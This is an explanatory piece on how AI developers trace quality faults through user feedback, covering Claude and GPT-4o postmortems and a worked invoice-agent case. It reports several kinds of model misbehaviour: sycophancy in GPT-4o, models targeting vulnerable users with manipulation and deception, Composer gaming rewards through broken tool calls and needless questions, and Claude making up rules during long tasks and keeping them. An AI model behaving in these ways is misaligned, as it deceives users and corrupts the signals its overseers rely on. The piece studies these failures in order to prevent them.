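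On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more of them to the wrong place. Complaints jumped the same day, but staff didn't immediately connect the two. A chart of complaints with every software change marked on it would have made the matching dates easier to see.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still passes a test that scores the final result. The results also varied too much for small declines to stand out. The compiler bug was especially hard to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers had unknowingly hidden it in December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

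Privacy controls also slowed the engineers. Anthropic limits how and when they can see users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. User reports helped because they described specific symptoms, and because engineers could more easily see the conversations that users submitted. For example, reports of trouble with Opus 3 led Anthropic to roll back the faulty code for that model eight days after it had done so for Haiku 3.5. For Sonnet 4, it rolled back the code as a precaution without reproducing the bug.

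Besides the continuous tests on its live servers, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic marked the problem as resolved on 17 September, a day before the date it gives for completing the routing repair on Amazon Bedrock. A developer with several platforms should mark a fault as resolved separately on each.

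### Whether the changes worked

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's next major postmortem (April 2026), covers the three changes to Claude Code whose effects the company's staff and tests at first missed. This time Anthropic could immediately rule out the API and the servers that run the model, where the 2025 faults had been. Better monitoring may have helped, although Anthropic doesn't attribute the quick result to its earlier changes.

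Staff began investigating in early March and again had trouble distinguishing the reported problems from normal variation. The three changes stayed in place for 34, 15 and 4 days.

The longest-lasting problem came from a deliberate choice. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program look frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly weaker results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users found the agent less intelligent, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. An evaluation alone could not have settled the choice, because it depended on how much quality users would give up for speed.

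An ordinary bug repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff all failed to catch it. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later gave its models the faulty code along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

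Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model, removes lines one at a time to measure their effect, and releases risky changes gradually. It says that users who submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples made the repairs possible. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises the company for leaving users without an explanation for seven weeks and argues that developers need information during an incident. With even a short notice that the company was investigating, users would have known to check their work more carefully.

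Some complaints are about deliberate restrictions that users don't know about. In November 2026, an Anthropic manager responded to claims that Claude was sabotaging long machine-learning projects. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), he denied that Anthropic had trained it to do so, but admitted that the company had secretly restricted some requests about language-model research after releasing Fable 5, and that hiding this had been wrong. Anthropic withdrew the restrictions on 10 June. He attributed other complaints to the model's habit of making up rules during a long task and keeping them after they had stopped being useful, which Anthropic hasn't yet fixed. Support staff need a list of deliberate restrictions so that they don't spend days investigating one as a bug.

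An investigation can also end without finding a single cause. OpenAI's Codex team found no large fault that explained the complaints of autumn 2025, but it did find several small ones, including a bug that made the agent switch languages in mid-sentence and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some users had complained about slowness although the team's charts showed that response times had improved. Sessions that users submitted showed that the agent was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user, johnzfitch, reports that another fault had been in released versions since 1 October. By his account, he sent OpenAI the cause and a way to reproduce it in January 2026, more than two months after the team published its findings, and the repair followed a day later.

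### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback helped engineers find faults in the Claude cases, but it had helped to create the fault in the ChatGPT update that drew the online complaints of April 2025, OpenAI's best-known withdrawal. OpenAI began releasing the update, a new version of its GPT-4o model, on 24 April. It was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

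The update had done well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

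OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, scores that make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked useful separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The trial before release relied partly on the same ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and their usage, so it was poorly suited to showing that people liked something that was bad for them.

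By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Staff made both decisions before working out the cause.

In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even if the metrics looked good. It also planned trials with volunteers and fuller release notes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. No release test had checked for sycophancy, and the written rule evidently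 didn't protect users without one.

### Training directly on feedback

If a developer trains its agent to produce whatever users approve of, and nobody can read the runs, then nobody can see what the agent did to earn the approval. A developer might still be tempted to do this because diagnosing faults is slow, especially with closed clients, which can send out ratings and records of undone actions without sending any text.

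In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, with approval from simulated users as the reward. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

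A hypothetical example shows why training can produce a model that manipulates only vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and 60% of all users approve of an honest answer. A manipulative answer wins approval from 95% of vulnerable users but only 30% of the rest. A model that manipulated everyone would have an approval rate of about 31%, so training would discourage it. A model that manipulated only vulnerable users would reach 60.7%, slightly more than an honest model, so training would favor it. A random sample of 300 conversations would include only about six with vulnerable users.

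Williams and Carroll also tried two remedies: mixing in further safety training and having another language model filter out bad answers. These helped in some settings but backfired in others, making the manipulation subtler. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows that the danger is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs in real products.

Later work found related problems in live use. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on signals from real users. In a comparison on live traffic, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But Cursor also found that the model learned to get good scores without doing better work. daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports that it avoided bad scores by producing broken tool calls and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. AI Beat's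 *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) explains that Cursor had originally removed malformed output from the training data, so a broken call on a hard task wasn't penalized.

The invoice firm could make the same mistake. If it rewarded the agent for bookings that clerks didn't reverse, the agent could improve its score by asking about every difficult invoice or timing out on it. It might also learn which clerks approve everything and stop asking them questions. The firm should therefore score every task that clients hand over, including those the agent never finishes.

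The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that training on preferences can penalise a correct answer that contradicts what the user believes. It adds that larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user wants to hear. Using a more capable model may therefore make the problem worse.

The most reliable safeguard is to use feedback to find faults and write tests, not as a reward. This is slower because people have to investigate the reports. An engineer can also still produce the same flattery by hand, by adjusting instructions until complaints fall. A developer that does train on feedback can give it less weight than checks of correctness, though OpenAI's experience shows that several small changes can together upset that balance. Outcomes such as whether the right supplier received the money are harder to influence than ratings,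 but they arrive weeks later.

Another approach is to track several kinds of user behaviour separately. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work that trained a model on whether users reacted positively. This improved results in live use but also created an incentive to exploit the measure. The new method predicts several user behaviours over different periods, so developers can see which one the model is exploiting and discourage the exploitation. This works only for behaviours that someone chose to record.

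Whatever the firm trains the agent on, it should keep one measure out of training, such as the random audits at its open clients. If clerks' ratings rise while the audited failure rate stays the same, the agent may only have become better at pleasing clerks. The firm can't tell from audits at open clients whether the agent has learned to treat closed clients differently, so the closed clients' own audits matter too.

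### The wrong-supplier fault from complaint to closure

In this invented example, the Harlow payment took place at client 17, a closed client, a few days after the firm released version 3.2.1 of its agent. The clerk's report arrived three weeks later.

| Time | What the firm learned | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:40 | Run R-83F1C9 paid the wrong supplier, and nobody can stop the payment | Treat the fault as serious, because money is leaving without any warning; client 17 pays Harlow Print and asks for the €4,180 back |
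| Day 1, 11:00 | Clerks have reported five wrong suppliers in the four weeks since the release, compared with one in the four weeks before | Look at the metadata before blaming the update |
| Day 1, 13:30 | When a search finds several suppliers, the agent now asks the clerk in 40% of cases, down from 90% | Return all clients to version 3.2.0 by 15:00 |
| Day 2 | On artificial invoices, version 3.2.1 usually pays whichever supplier the search lists first | Ask client 17 to check its trace; send all closed clients a diagnostic program |
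| Day 3 | Client 17 returns the reason code "several similar names, first one chosen" | Don't request the trace itself |
| Day 5 | Clients and reviewers have found 48 wrong payments | Give each client the run numbers, so that it can recover its money |
| Day 8 | Version 3.2.2 passes the old tests and the new one | Release it to five clients, and to the rest on day 15 |
| Day 64 | One wrong payment in four weeks of ambiguous searches | Close the case |

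The reports alone were weak evidence. Even if the update had changed nothing, there was about an 11% chance that at least five of the six reports would fall in the later period. The metadata gave much clearer evidence, because about 1,600 searches in each period had returned several suppliers. The firm couldn't have seen the fault in its overall failure rate, because version 3.2.1 caused about ten extra wrong payments a week, while chance typically moves the weekly total of 400 failures by about 20.

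Going back to version 3.2.0 also brought back a connection problem that the update had repaired and that caused about 30 time-outs a week. The firm accepted the time-outs, since clerks see them at once and can process the invoice themselves. It made this decision before it could reproduce the error.

On day 2, engineers tested version 3.2.1 in 100 runs with an invented pair of similar suppliers. In half of the runs, the search listed the right company first, and every payment the agent made without asking was correct. In the other half, the search listed the wrong company first, and 26 of the 29 payments the agent made without asking went to that company. Real searches usually list the right company first, which is why only about one in 20 real payments made without asking had gone to the wrong company.

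The engineers traced the change to a new instruction to avoid unnecessary questions, which the firm had added because clerks complained about them. In Pan, Hong and Xie's classification, this is a failure in the agent's working loop, because the search tool worked but the agent skipped a check. The firm therefore put the repair outside the model, in the booking tool. After an ambiguous search, the tool now refuses the payment unless the bank account on the invoice matches the chosen supplier's or the clerk has picked the supplier herself. The regression test uses 20 invented pairs of names, each in both orders.

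To find the other errors, the firm listed 960 payments that version 3.2.1 had made without asking after an ambiguous search. Its reviewers checked the 576 at open clients and found 29 errors. They started with the oldest payments, because the firm would delete the traces of those within two days. Closed clients ran the diagnostic on the other 384, had their own staff check the mismatches, and reported 19 errors. Clerks had reported only five of these 48 errors.

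After the full release on day 15, the firm counted errors for four weeks, then waited three more weeks for late complaints. It found one wrong payment in about 1,600 ambiguous searches, made after the agent asked a clerk to choose and the clerk picked the wrong company. Even counting that payment, the 95% upper limit on the error rate was about 0.35%, compared with a measured rate of 3% on version 3.2.1.

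The five clerks who had reported the fault received a short explanation of its cause and the repair, including that the agent would again ask more questions. Three of the 48 payments were still missing when the firm closed the case, and the affected clients were trying to recover them from the companies that had received the money.
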